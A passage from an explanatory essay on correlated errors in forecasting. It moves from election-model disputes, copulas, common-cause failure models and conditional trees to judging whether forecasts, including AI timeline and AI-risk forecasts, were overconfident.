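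Gelman argues that the correlations between unlike states were too low, and that FiveThirtyEight had probably added long-tailed errors to each state independently. Low correlations would also explain the overly wide interval that he and his colleagues had noticed in September, when the forecast's 95% interval for Biden's share in Florida ran from 42% to 60%. Suppose a modeller treats all 50 states as equal in size and wants the national forecast to have a typical error of 3 points. If the states' errors have a correlation of 0.8, each state needs a typical error of 3.3 points. If the correlation is 0.3, more of the errors cancel, so each state needs a typical error of 5.4 points. The national probability can therefore look right while the state forecasts are much too uncertain.

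According to Gelman, Silver replied that FiveThirtyEight's correlations "actually are based on microdata" and that the Economist team kept making wrong assumptions about a method it could have read about. Silver agreed that modellers should look at extreme cases, but he called the complaints "more debatable than wrong" and the model "directionally the right approach". Gelman answered that he had tried to read the method and found it hard to follow. He also said he was objecting to the direction itself, since a win for Trump in New Jersey ought to raise Trump's chance in Alaska.

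Silver's position has something to be said for it. A reader of the post argued that an upset larger than any plausible national swing probably has a local cause, in which case New Jersey would tell us little about Alaska. That is an argument for Alaska staying near 80%, though, and the figure fell. For a fall, the parties would have to be trading voters, so that whatever won Trump New Jersey cost him support in places like Alaska. This can happen over decades. But most of the doubt in October 2020 was about polling errors and late swings, and Gelman expected large ones to go the same way in most states. (He did concede that polling errors can be negatively correlated, since in 2016 they ran in opposite directions in some states.)

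The Economist team had ruled out such results by setting negative correlations to zero, as *Digging into election models* (2020), an outside comparison of the two forecasts, also points out. It found that the models differed surprisingly little overall. The odd correlations hardly affected the forecast of who would win, which was what most readers wanted to know, but they mattered a lot to anyone who wanted to update the forecast on election night as the first states reported.

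### Moving the shared error after fitting

Modellers can find such faults by varying the shared error and checking how the forecast changes. This used to be slow because each variation required refitting the whole model. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026) introduced a faster method in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* and tested it on the Economist's model.

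Fitting the model produces 1,000 draws, each a possible combination of polling errors and opinion in every state. To see what the forecast would be if the polls leaned Democratic, Han and colleagues keep the same draws and give more weight to those in which the polls did lean that way. They change the weights in 30 small stages. If a few draws come to hold so much of the weight that the sample is worth fewer than 500 equally weighted draws, they run a short simulation from the current draws to get a new sample.

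Han and colleagues returned to the 2016 polls as they stood two weeks before the vote. The model normally assumes that the shared error is equally likely to favour either party, but they moved the centre of that assumption by about 1 point of vote share. This lowered Clinton's estimated support in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and shifted enough electoral votes that the paper calls headline figures such as an 80% chance of a Democratic win "highly sensitive" to where the error is centred. The modellers could not have worked out from the polls which centre was right.

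Changing the pattern of correlations can narrow a national forecast, even though stronger links between states normally widen it. The team normally builds its matrix from three parts demographic similarity to one part uniform correlation, which links every pair of states equally. When Han and colleagues raised the uniform part to about half, the range of likely electoral votes became much narrower. This was probably because the 2016 polls were better for Clinton than the economic forecast was. If all states can easily move together, the polls can shift every state away from the economic forecast at once, which leaves less doubt about the result.

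With weaker uniform links, the model also wrongly attributed some of the gap between polls and economy to the terms for interview method and type of voter, which the modellers remove before forecasting. So a shared error term doesn't simply widen a forecast, and a modeller has to try several settings to learn what it does.

Han and colleagues recommend letting the centre of the shared error differ from zero and using information from earlier elections. The Economist team had considered the second idea. Gelman, Goodrich and Han (2024), in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, mention research showing that if a state's polls favour one party in one election, they tend to favour it in the next. The team left this out of its model because it assumed pollsters would try to correct the lean.

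### Copulas

A copula is a formula that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution while leaving each of them unchanged. It lets a forecaster estimate the chance of each step first, then choose how the steps depend on each other.

The usual kind is the Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from the bell curve. To apply it to the six steps with a correlation of 0.5, give each step a hidden score:

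score = √0.5 × (a draw shared by all six steps) + √0.5 × (a draw of its own)

Both draws come from a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the resulting score follows the same curve. A step holds if its score is below 0.52, a cutoff that gives each step a 70% chance of holding. All six scores are below 0.52 in 33% of runs, so the chance that all six steps hold is 33%.

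| Correlation between hidden scores | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all six steps hold | 12% | 20% | 33% | 48% | 70% |

The formula uses the correlation between the scores, which nobody observes. When two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the two yes-or-no outcomes have a correlation of only 0.32. A forecaster who estimates 0.32 from how often the events happen together and enters it into the formula will get an answer that is too low.

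The Gaussian copula also has very little tail dependence, which is the tendency of extreme errors to occur together. If two events' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each event has a 1 in 20 chance, the second happens 24% of the time when the first does. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, that figure falls to 5%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the events get rarer. A copula built on the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom gives 34% and 26% in the same two cases. The two copulas are hard to tell apart using ordinary data, because they differ mostly in events that have hardly ever happened.

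Lenders have lost money by misjudging correlation. *On Default Correlation* (Li, 1999) proposed using copulas to model how defaults by different borrowers are linked. Banks pooled hundreds of loans or bonds and sold slices of the pool, the safest of which lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the safest slice loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. With a Gaussian copula, it is about 0.6% for a correlation of 0.1 and 4% for a correlation of 0.3, so almost all the risk in the safest slice comes from the correlation.

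Wired's *The formula that killed Wall Street* made Li's formula famous as a cause of the 2008 financial crisis, and described bond investors, banks, ratings agencies and regulators adopting it. HPCwire (2009), which summarised that story, blamed correlations taken from a short period when house prices were rising fast. Rising prices hide the risk that many mortgages will default together, because a borrower in trouble can sell the house and repay the loan. When prices fell across the country, borrowers everywhere lost that option at the same time.

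Researchers and commentators disagree about how much the formula is to blame. Naked Capitalism's *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (2012) argues that banks used it widely for pools of corporate loans, but not to create the mortgage-based pools that did the worst damage. In *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (2013), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews with people in the market to trace how banks used these models. In a solo article, MacKenzie describes the mortgage-based pools as "a kind of epistemic orphan", at the edge of attention for specialists in both mortgage bonds and pools of corporate debt. If Naked Capitalism is right, the popular story is wrong to blame the formula, but investors who bought the safest slices as nearly riskless were still relying on a low correlation, whichever model the figure came from.

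In a companion article, MacKenzie and Spears speculate that widely used financial models help organisations coordinate with one another. That would be a reason to keep a model people know is crude, and everyone who used it would share its errors.

### Common causes

Reactor engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, they will both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But one badly written maintenance procedure or one flood can disable both.

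Engineers often handle this with what they call the beta-factor model. They split each pump's failures into those that affect it alone and those that hit both, and give the name beta to the fraction that hit both. With a failure probability q for each pump,

P(both fail) = beta × q + ((1 − beta) × q)²

If each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and a tenth of those failures hit both pumps, the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that both fail separately is about 1 in 12,000. Together these make about 1 in 900, eleven times the 1 in 10,000 expected if the pumps failed independently. A third pump would barely help if the common causes disable it too, since the chance that all three fail would still be about 1 in 1,000.

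A common cause is a physical event, whereas Deng's identical pumps are linked by uncertainty about the failure rate they share. An engineer who knows that rate exactly still has to allow for common causes, so a thorough study includes both common causes and uncertainty about the rate.

The method works with the chance that each step in the argument fails, meaning that it doesn't hold. Each of the six steps has a 30% chance of failing. If a tenth of that 30% comes from a shared cause that would make all six fail, the chance that all six hold is 14%, slightly more than the 12% if the steps were independent. If half of it does, the chance is 27%.

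A small common cause therefore matters far more for safeguards than for a chain of doubtful steps. The four safeguards would all fail together 1 time in 10,000 if they were independent, but about 1 time in 100 if a tenth of their failures were common to all four. The nuclear industry can estimate this shared fraction, beta, from records of equipment failures at many plants. AI developers have no comparable record for alignment techniques, so any value of beta for them is a guess. Still, a guess of 10% is far easier to defend than assuming independence, which sets beta to zero.

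### Bounds that assume nothing

A forecaster who has no idea how the steps are related can fall back on Fréchet's limits. For the chance that n events all happen, they are

lower limit = sum of the probabilities − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative
upper limit = the smallest of the probabilities

For six steps at 70%, these give the range of 0 to 70% from earlier, which is too wide to be much use.

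The range is much narrower when each step is close to certain. If six steps each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is between 70% and 95%, however they are linked. Assuming independence gives 74%, close to the bottom. For the two pumps, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 1 in 100. If the plant would be acceptably safe even at 1 in 100, engineers don't need to study how the pumps are linked. Otherwise, the safety case depends on the link, and they should look for common causes of failure.

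### Mixing whole structures

A shared error term, a copula and a beta factor each assume one pattern of dependence. Someone who doubts that pattern can weight several patterns and add up the weighted results. The weights in this table are only an illustration.

| Structure | Chance that all six steps hold | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps unrelated | 12% | 30% | 3.5 points |
| Shared error term, standard deviation 1 | 23% | 40% | 9.0 points |
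| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 6.6 points |
| Steps stand or fall together | 70% | 10% | 7.0 points |
| Mixture | 26% | 100% | |

The last structure has a tenth of the weight but contributes more than a quarter of the final estimate. In an estimate of the probability that several events all happen, leaving out an unlikely structure with strong links usually causes a larger error than misjudging a likely one with weak links.

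The weights should also change as evidence arrives, as in the earlier example of the two worlds. If a forecaster puts 90% weight on the steps being unrelated and 10% on them all holding or all failing together, and the first four steps then hold, the 10% rises to 24%.

For a quantity such as a date, the simulation should pick one model at random in each run and use it throughout. Suppose one model puts the date at 2030, give or take two years, and another at 2045, give or take four. The resulting mixture keeps both groups of dates, while averaging the two answers gives 2037 or 2038, which is unlikely under either model.

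No list of structures is complete, so some forecasters reserve a little probability for whatever they have missed. In *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020), written the day before the election, Gelman listed possible surprises in turnout, unexpected polling errors, vote suppression, bugs in the code and conceptual mistakes in the model. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to something that makes the model worthless, and would call the race a coin toss in that case, a 96% forecast becomes 94%. The adjustment is crude, but it takes one line of arithmetic and readers can dispute the 5%.

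### Trees of conditional questions

A forecaster can ask directly about what the steps have in common instead of choosing a correlation. The forecaster starts with one shared question, such as whether AI progress will be fast, and then estimates the chance of each step if the answer is yes and if it is no. This is a small Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each question depend only on the questions linked to it.

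The two-world example that earlier gave a 27% chance of all six steps happening is a network of this kind, with even odds on the top question. It needs 13 numbers, one for the top question and two for each step. Giving a probability for every combination of six yes-or-no steps would take 63. The network needs fewer because it assumes that the steps are independent once the answer to the top question is known. A second common cause would break that assumption.

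Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used trees like this to study the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). The researchers first interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and the extinction risk if it did or didn't happen.

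These answers have to be consistent with each other. If a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of a warning event at 10%, and would raise the extinction estimate to 30% after the event, then the estimate must fall to about 2.2% if the event doesn't happen. This is because 10% of 30% plus 90% of 2.2% is 5%. If the forecaster wouldn't lower the estimate that far, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

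McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer could be expected to change a forecaster's view, as a percentage of the largest change any answer could produce. They compared a selection of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs scored nine times as high on average. Their best question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%, against 0.3% for the best question from the sites. So even the most useful event from the interviews would settle only a small part of the disagreement.

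The sample was small, and participants had the hard task of making quick conditional forecasts of unlikely events decades away. They were either very worried experts or fairly sceptical superforecasters, so the study can't separate what people believed from how well they forecast.

Trees can also reintroduce an independence assumption. The participants judged each event separately. Suppose two events would each double someone's estimate of a small risk. Seeing both should roughly quadruple the estimate if they are separate pieces of evidence, but little more than double it if one nearly always comes with the other. Answers about one event at a time don't show which case applies, so an analyst who multiplies the two effects has assumed that the events are unrelated.

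### What AI forecasters already use

AI forecasters have adopted several of these methods, sometimes without presenting them as ways to handle shared error.

| Method | Where AI forecasters use it | What they leave independent or unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| One shared draw | Models that extend METR's time-horizon trend draw a single doubling time for each run | The link between the doubling time and the horizon that AI must reach |
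| Correlated inputs | The *AI 2027* timeline model, with a correlation of 0.7 between its gaps | The link between the gaps and the starting date |
| Common causes | Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques and their weak points | How likely each common cause is |
| Mixed structures | The AI Futures group's 2026 update, which weights three methods | Assumptions that all three methods share |
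| Conditional steps | Carlsmith's six premises | Nothing in principle, if people condition fully |
| Conditional trees | McCaslin and colleagues' study of extinction risk | Links between the events |

METR's eight-parameter model uses none of these methods for its inputs. Adding a copula would take a few extra lines of code, but METR would then have to choose a correlation between the model's two most important inputs, and no data exist to determine it.

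Forecasters can also correct for the same dependence twice. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities already account for dependence between steps, so adding a copula would count it again and raise his 5% estimate. A copula or a shared error term is the right tool for standalone probabilities, such as answers from a survey that asked about each step without mentioning the others.

Election modellers have a couple of dozen past elections to check their correlations against, and the Economist team still had to assume most of Σ. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases, but they can still do what Han and colleagues did and show how the forecast changes with the assumed correlation. For the six steps, correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give 20%, 33% and 48%. Readers who see all three figures can choose the one that matches their own view of how the steps are linked. A forecast that gives only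 12% hides that choice from them.

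## How can one tell whether a forecast was overconfident?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If they are overconfident, events they call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time, or the true values fall outside their ranges too often. The obvious test is to compare someone's old forecasts with the outcomes once they are known. Shared error weakens this test as well as the forecast, because a hundred outcomes that depend on one cause are hardly better evidence about the forecaster than a handful.

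The test needs a lot of events even when they are independent. Gelman and colleagues take ten independent events, each forecast at 70%. The typical effect of luck on the success rate is its standard error,

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.14

or 14 points, so anything from about 50% to 90% is consistent with good calibration. Bad forecasters pass this test easily. Someone whose "70%" events really happen half the time would land in that range 62% of the time.

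Extreme forecasts are even harder to check. A 95% interval should miss one time in 20, and 20 presidential elections take 80 years. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain the result only 85% of the time, they still have a better than even chance of missing at most once in ten elections, so the forecaster could easily seem well calibrated.

### Ten elections are not 500 tests

Election forecasters also predict 50 states, so ten elections seem to offer 500 tests. But the errors within one election are correlated. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for how precisely the results reveal a forecaster's accuracy. With T elections, N states in each, and a correlation of ρ between correct calls in the same election,

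variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

where σ² is the variance of a single call. This is the earlier formula for averages, applied within each election, so adding states shrinks only the first term. If ρ is 0.2, the 500 state results are worth about 46 independent ones, and if it is 0.5, about 20. Counting counties wouldn't help much, because neighbouring counties share even more of their errors.

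In October 2020 Gelman and Elliott Morris tested their own election model for the Economist. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* describes how Morris fitted the model to the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections as if they hadn't happened yet. Nearly 10% of the 150 state results fell outside the 95% intervals, nearly twice the expected 5%, and a couple were three or four standard deviations off.

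The misses went in both directions, so Gelman concluded that the model was underestimating extreme results in individual states. If the misses had all gone the same way in the same year, one unlucky election could have explained them. Replacing the bell curve with a t-distribution helped only a little. He and Morris had missed the problem because they were watching the swing states and the national total, while the bad misses were in places like Hawaii and Wyoming. They didn't change the model until after the election because the problem would hardly affect the national forecast.

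The 10% figure is less reliable than it looks. A reader who repeated the exercise got much worse results, and in the discussion Morris found that his code had exported 90% intervals for the old elections instead of 95% ones. He fixed the code and still thought the published charts were right. The team had also tested an earlier version of the model on the same three elections, so they were hardly a new test. This problem is worse in backtests of AI forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into them.

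### How long it takes to rank forecasters

Grimmer and colleagues asked how many elections a skilled forecaster would need to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who tosses a coin. They assumed that elections are independent and that the forecaster's skill never changes, and both assumptions make skill easier to demonstrate.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
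| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had called three of the last four elections correctly, which corresponds to the 75% row. Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. If the favourite's true chance of winning is 89% in every election, a forecaster who always says 89% would need 2,588 years to reliably outscore one who always says 85%.

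Using state results speeds this up only a little. Grimmer and colleagues assumed FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was correct, simulated thousands of years of elections from it, and measured how long other forecasts would take to score noticeably worse. For The Economist's forecast, this took 84 years using state results and more than 4,000 years using one measure of electoral votes.

These discouraging numbers mostly concern forecasters who nearly agree, but one election can count heavily against a forecaster who was almost certain. Clinton's loss in 2016 was 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which gave her a 71% chance of winning, as under a forecast of 99%. The 99% forecast did far worse, though this doesn't show that 71% was right.

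Grimmer and colleagues also say that forecasters' published intervals are "highly overoptimistic" because they leave out several sources of error, such as uncertainty about the form of the model. This is plausible, but the argument is based on how forecasters build their models, and by the paper's own arithmetic there have been too few elections to confirm it.

### Forty questions about one fact

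Dozens of questions about AI resolve every year, but many of them may depend on how fast AI models improved that year. They may therefore be less useful for detecting overconfidence than the same number of independent questions.

Suppose someone forecasts 40 milestones for next year and gives each a 70% chance. Progress is equally likely to be fast, in which case each milestone has a 90% chance, or slow, in which case each has a 50% chance. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since the average is 70%, but the share of milestones that happen next year will almost never be near 70%. About 36 of the 40 will happen if progress is fast, making the forecaster look far too cautious, and about 20 will happen if it is slow, making the same forecaster look badly overconfident.

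The correlation between any two outcomes in this example is 0.19, so the 40 questions provide as much information as 4.7 independent ones. The standard error of the success rate is 21 points, compared with 7 if the outcomes were independent. Reducing it to 7 points would take between eight and nine years of such questions, and longer if fast years tend to follow fast years.

AI test scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how AI models rank on different tests and finds a median correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. These correlations are between scores, not forecasters' errors, and they are high partly because the comparison covers models released years apart. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The cause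 may be a single general ability, or AI companies may be paying to improve every skill separately at the same time. Either way, a forecaster who misjudges the common cause will be wrong about many tests at once.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the first grading of the scenario *AI 2027*, combines 15 numerical predictions into one figure and concludes that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the project considers less central than the other categories, so it averaged within each category first. The seven also overlap a good deal, which is another reason not to count them as seven separate results.

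Not everything in that list moved together, though. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. Misses in both directions suggest that the list contains more than one independent test, though clearly fewer than 15.

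Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts. In January the blog's author named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five that had about a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had managed three of the first group, counting one probable case, and arguably one of the second. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect four and one by December, so the count is consistent with good calibration. Yet the author judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. When each milestone arrives is more informative than whether it arrives by a deadline.

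Older records are no more decisive. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found only weak, inconclusive evidence of bias.

### Other ways to be overconfident

When a forecaster wrongly assumes independence, the parts of the forecast do well but the combination does badly. Frequent misses can also have other causes. The earlier AI timeline had four five-year stages. If the stages have a correlation of 0.5 and the forecaster treats them as independent, the 90% range for each stage will contain the truth 90% of the time, but the 90% range for the total will contain it only 70% of the time.

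A forecast can also be centred on the wrong value. In the survey of 2025 AI forecasts that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters then assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. They needed a better starting figure and a higher growth rate, and linking this question more closely to others would not have fixed the error.

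A forecast's miss is a shared error rather than a wrong centre if the forecaster could not have known its direction in advance. Nobody could have known the direction of the 2016 polling error.

Some people give ranges that are too narrow, even on a single question. To test for this, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked readers roughly 30 questions, half of which called for a range they were 90% sure of, and offered to email them their record every January from 2026 to 2030. A calibrated reader should miss one or two of 15 such ranges. If the questions were independent, that reader would miss five or more only about one time in 80, but this would happen more often if one surprise about AI progress could push several answers outside their ranges.

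Past results conflict on whether AI forecasts have been overconfident. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that only two of 16 numerical questions had answers inside the crowd's middle 50% range, when about eight should have. Both were about how many research papers would appear on some topic, which is easy to extrapolate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, however, reports that the 90% ranges in a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts had missed only once, on when AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. Ranges can pass such a test by being too wide to be of much use.

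Finally, the outcome may be something the model left out. The 2020 election models assumed that both candidates would stay on the ballot and that officials would count the votes as usual. These assumptions hardly matter for a 50% interval, as Gelman and colleagues note, but a 95% interval depends on them. In the 2025 AI survey, forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. In April OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, so the answer was neither yes nor no.

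### Why forecasters might want to be wrong

Forecasters have reasons to overstate or understate their certainty. Readers want to know who will win, and a forecaster who says "I'm not sure" may lose them to one who sounds certain. Gelman and colleagues compare forecasters to car mechanics, who do better to name a fault confidently than to admit ignorance and lose the customer. Confident forecasters also don't always suffer for being wrong. For example, Sam Wang was explaining the polls in the New York Times soon after his 2016 forecast failed.

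Fear of a memorable mistake pulls forecasters towards caution, since a bold forecast that proves wrong can hurt their reputation more than one that proves right helps it. Someone whose 50% intervals are wide enough to contain the truth 70% of the time will look good year after year. Silver said that FiveThirtyEight made fairly conservative choices about extreme outcomes, but maintained that its 20% forecasts "really mean 20%". In the site's own record of its political forecasts, events given a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, and events given an 80% chance happened 88% of the time. This is weak evidence of too much caution, because the record's hundreds of thousands of forecasts include daily forecasts of the same races and come from only a few election years.

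Competition can push forecasts toward the consensus or away from it. Economists' models suggest that people who fear looking inaccurate stay closer to the consensus than their own information warrants, which also makes their errors more alike. In a contest where only the best forecaster is rewarded, people exaggerate what they know that others don't.

For long-range AI forecasts, these rewards barely depend on accuracy. Nobody will score a forecast about 2100 in time to affect its author's career, and if someone wrongly dismissed the risk of extinction, nobody would survive to hold them to account. Even short-range predictions mostly go unscored. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, says that most such commentary "is never checked". It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. This grading is useful, but we can't tell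 whether a 48% hit rate shows overconfidence without knowing how sure the forecasters were.

### Does caution make a forecast useless?

One objection is that anyone can add shared error until every forecast is close to 50%. Gelman and colleagues' simplified version of the 2020 race shows how. They forecast that Biden would win 54% of the two-party vote and assumed he needed 51.7% to win the Electoral College. The table extends their calculation to larger errors and to the popular vote, which he needed only 50% to win.

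| Typical error in Biden's vote share | Chance he wins the Electoral College | Chance he wins the popular vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 87% | 98% |
| 3 points | 78% | 91% |
| 4 points | 72% | 84% |
| 10 points | 59% | 66% |

If a forecaster assumes a large enough polling error, the polls become useless, and there is no natural place to stop increasing that error. In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman ask what chance Trump had of winning California in 2020. If 1 in 40,000 seems too low, they see no clear reason to prefer 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 50. They add that overstating such chances could make people overreact to them.

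The objection is right about extreme events, where no data can determine the number. It is much weaker for ordinary shared error, because past forecast errors show roughly how large that error tends to be. The shared error in presidential polls has averaged 1.2 points of vote share, so a forecaster who assumed 10 points would be ignoring the evidence as badly as one who assumed 0.2.

Nor does shared error always pull towards 50%. It can raise the chance in the six-step argument from 12% to as much as 70%.

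Excess caution still worsens a forecast's score, by an amount that depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, saying 90% when the true chance is 99% adds the same expected penalty as saying 99% when the true chance is 90%. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the second error adds about twice as much as the first. The logarithmic score is closer to how most people would feel about a missed catastrophe, so some extra uncertainty is easier to forgive in a forecast of catastrophe than in a forecast of who will win an election.

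### What to check before the outcome

Since outcomes are scarce, most useful checks have to be made before the outcome is known. One method is to examine what the forecast would predict if part of it turned out wrong. The test of New Jersey against Alaska worked this way, and it can catch correlations that are too high as well as too low. A reader of Morris and colleagues' work pointed out that Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of the Economist's 40,000 simulations and won the presidency in every one of them. Winning Ohio would have been a very good sign for Biden, but the modellers wondered whether zero exceptions was too few. FiveThirtyEight's model, which had low correlations, seemed to give Biden a 50% chance of winning the presidency even if he lost California, one of the safest Democratic states.

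The same check works by hand for AI timelines. Suppose a forecast has four stages, each expected to take five years, and the first takes nine. A forecaster who treats the stages as independent would still expect the other three to take 15 years in total. With a correlation of 0.5 between stages, that rises to 21 years. Anyone who thinks 15 is too low believes the stages are linked and should widen the original forecast.

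Another check is to double the shared error and see how much the forecast changes. In the 2020 example, going from 2 points to 4 raises the chance that Biden loses the Electoral College from 13% to 28%, about double. The chance that he loses the popular vote rises from 2% to 16%, a much larger proportional increase. Forecasts near certainty are the most sensitive, so a forecaster who says 98% has more need to justify the assumed error than one who says 70%. If doubling the error hardly changes the forecast, its exact size matters little.

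A forecast's history is also evidence of whether it was overconfident. Nobody should be able to predict which way a sound probability will move next, because it should already reflect anything predictable. It follows that if a probability starts at p, the squares of all its changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up to p × (1 − p) on average. For a forecast that starts at 90%, that average is 0.09. If it falls to 70%, climbs back to 90% and then comes true, the squares are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.09. A forecast that keeps swinging more than this was probably overconfident at the start.

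The rule applies less strictly to dates, because it concerns averages and forecasters usually publish medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later in three consecutive revisions between April 2025 and January 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so this run alone is weak evidence that he could have predicted the later dates.
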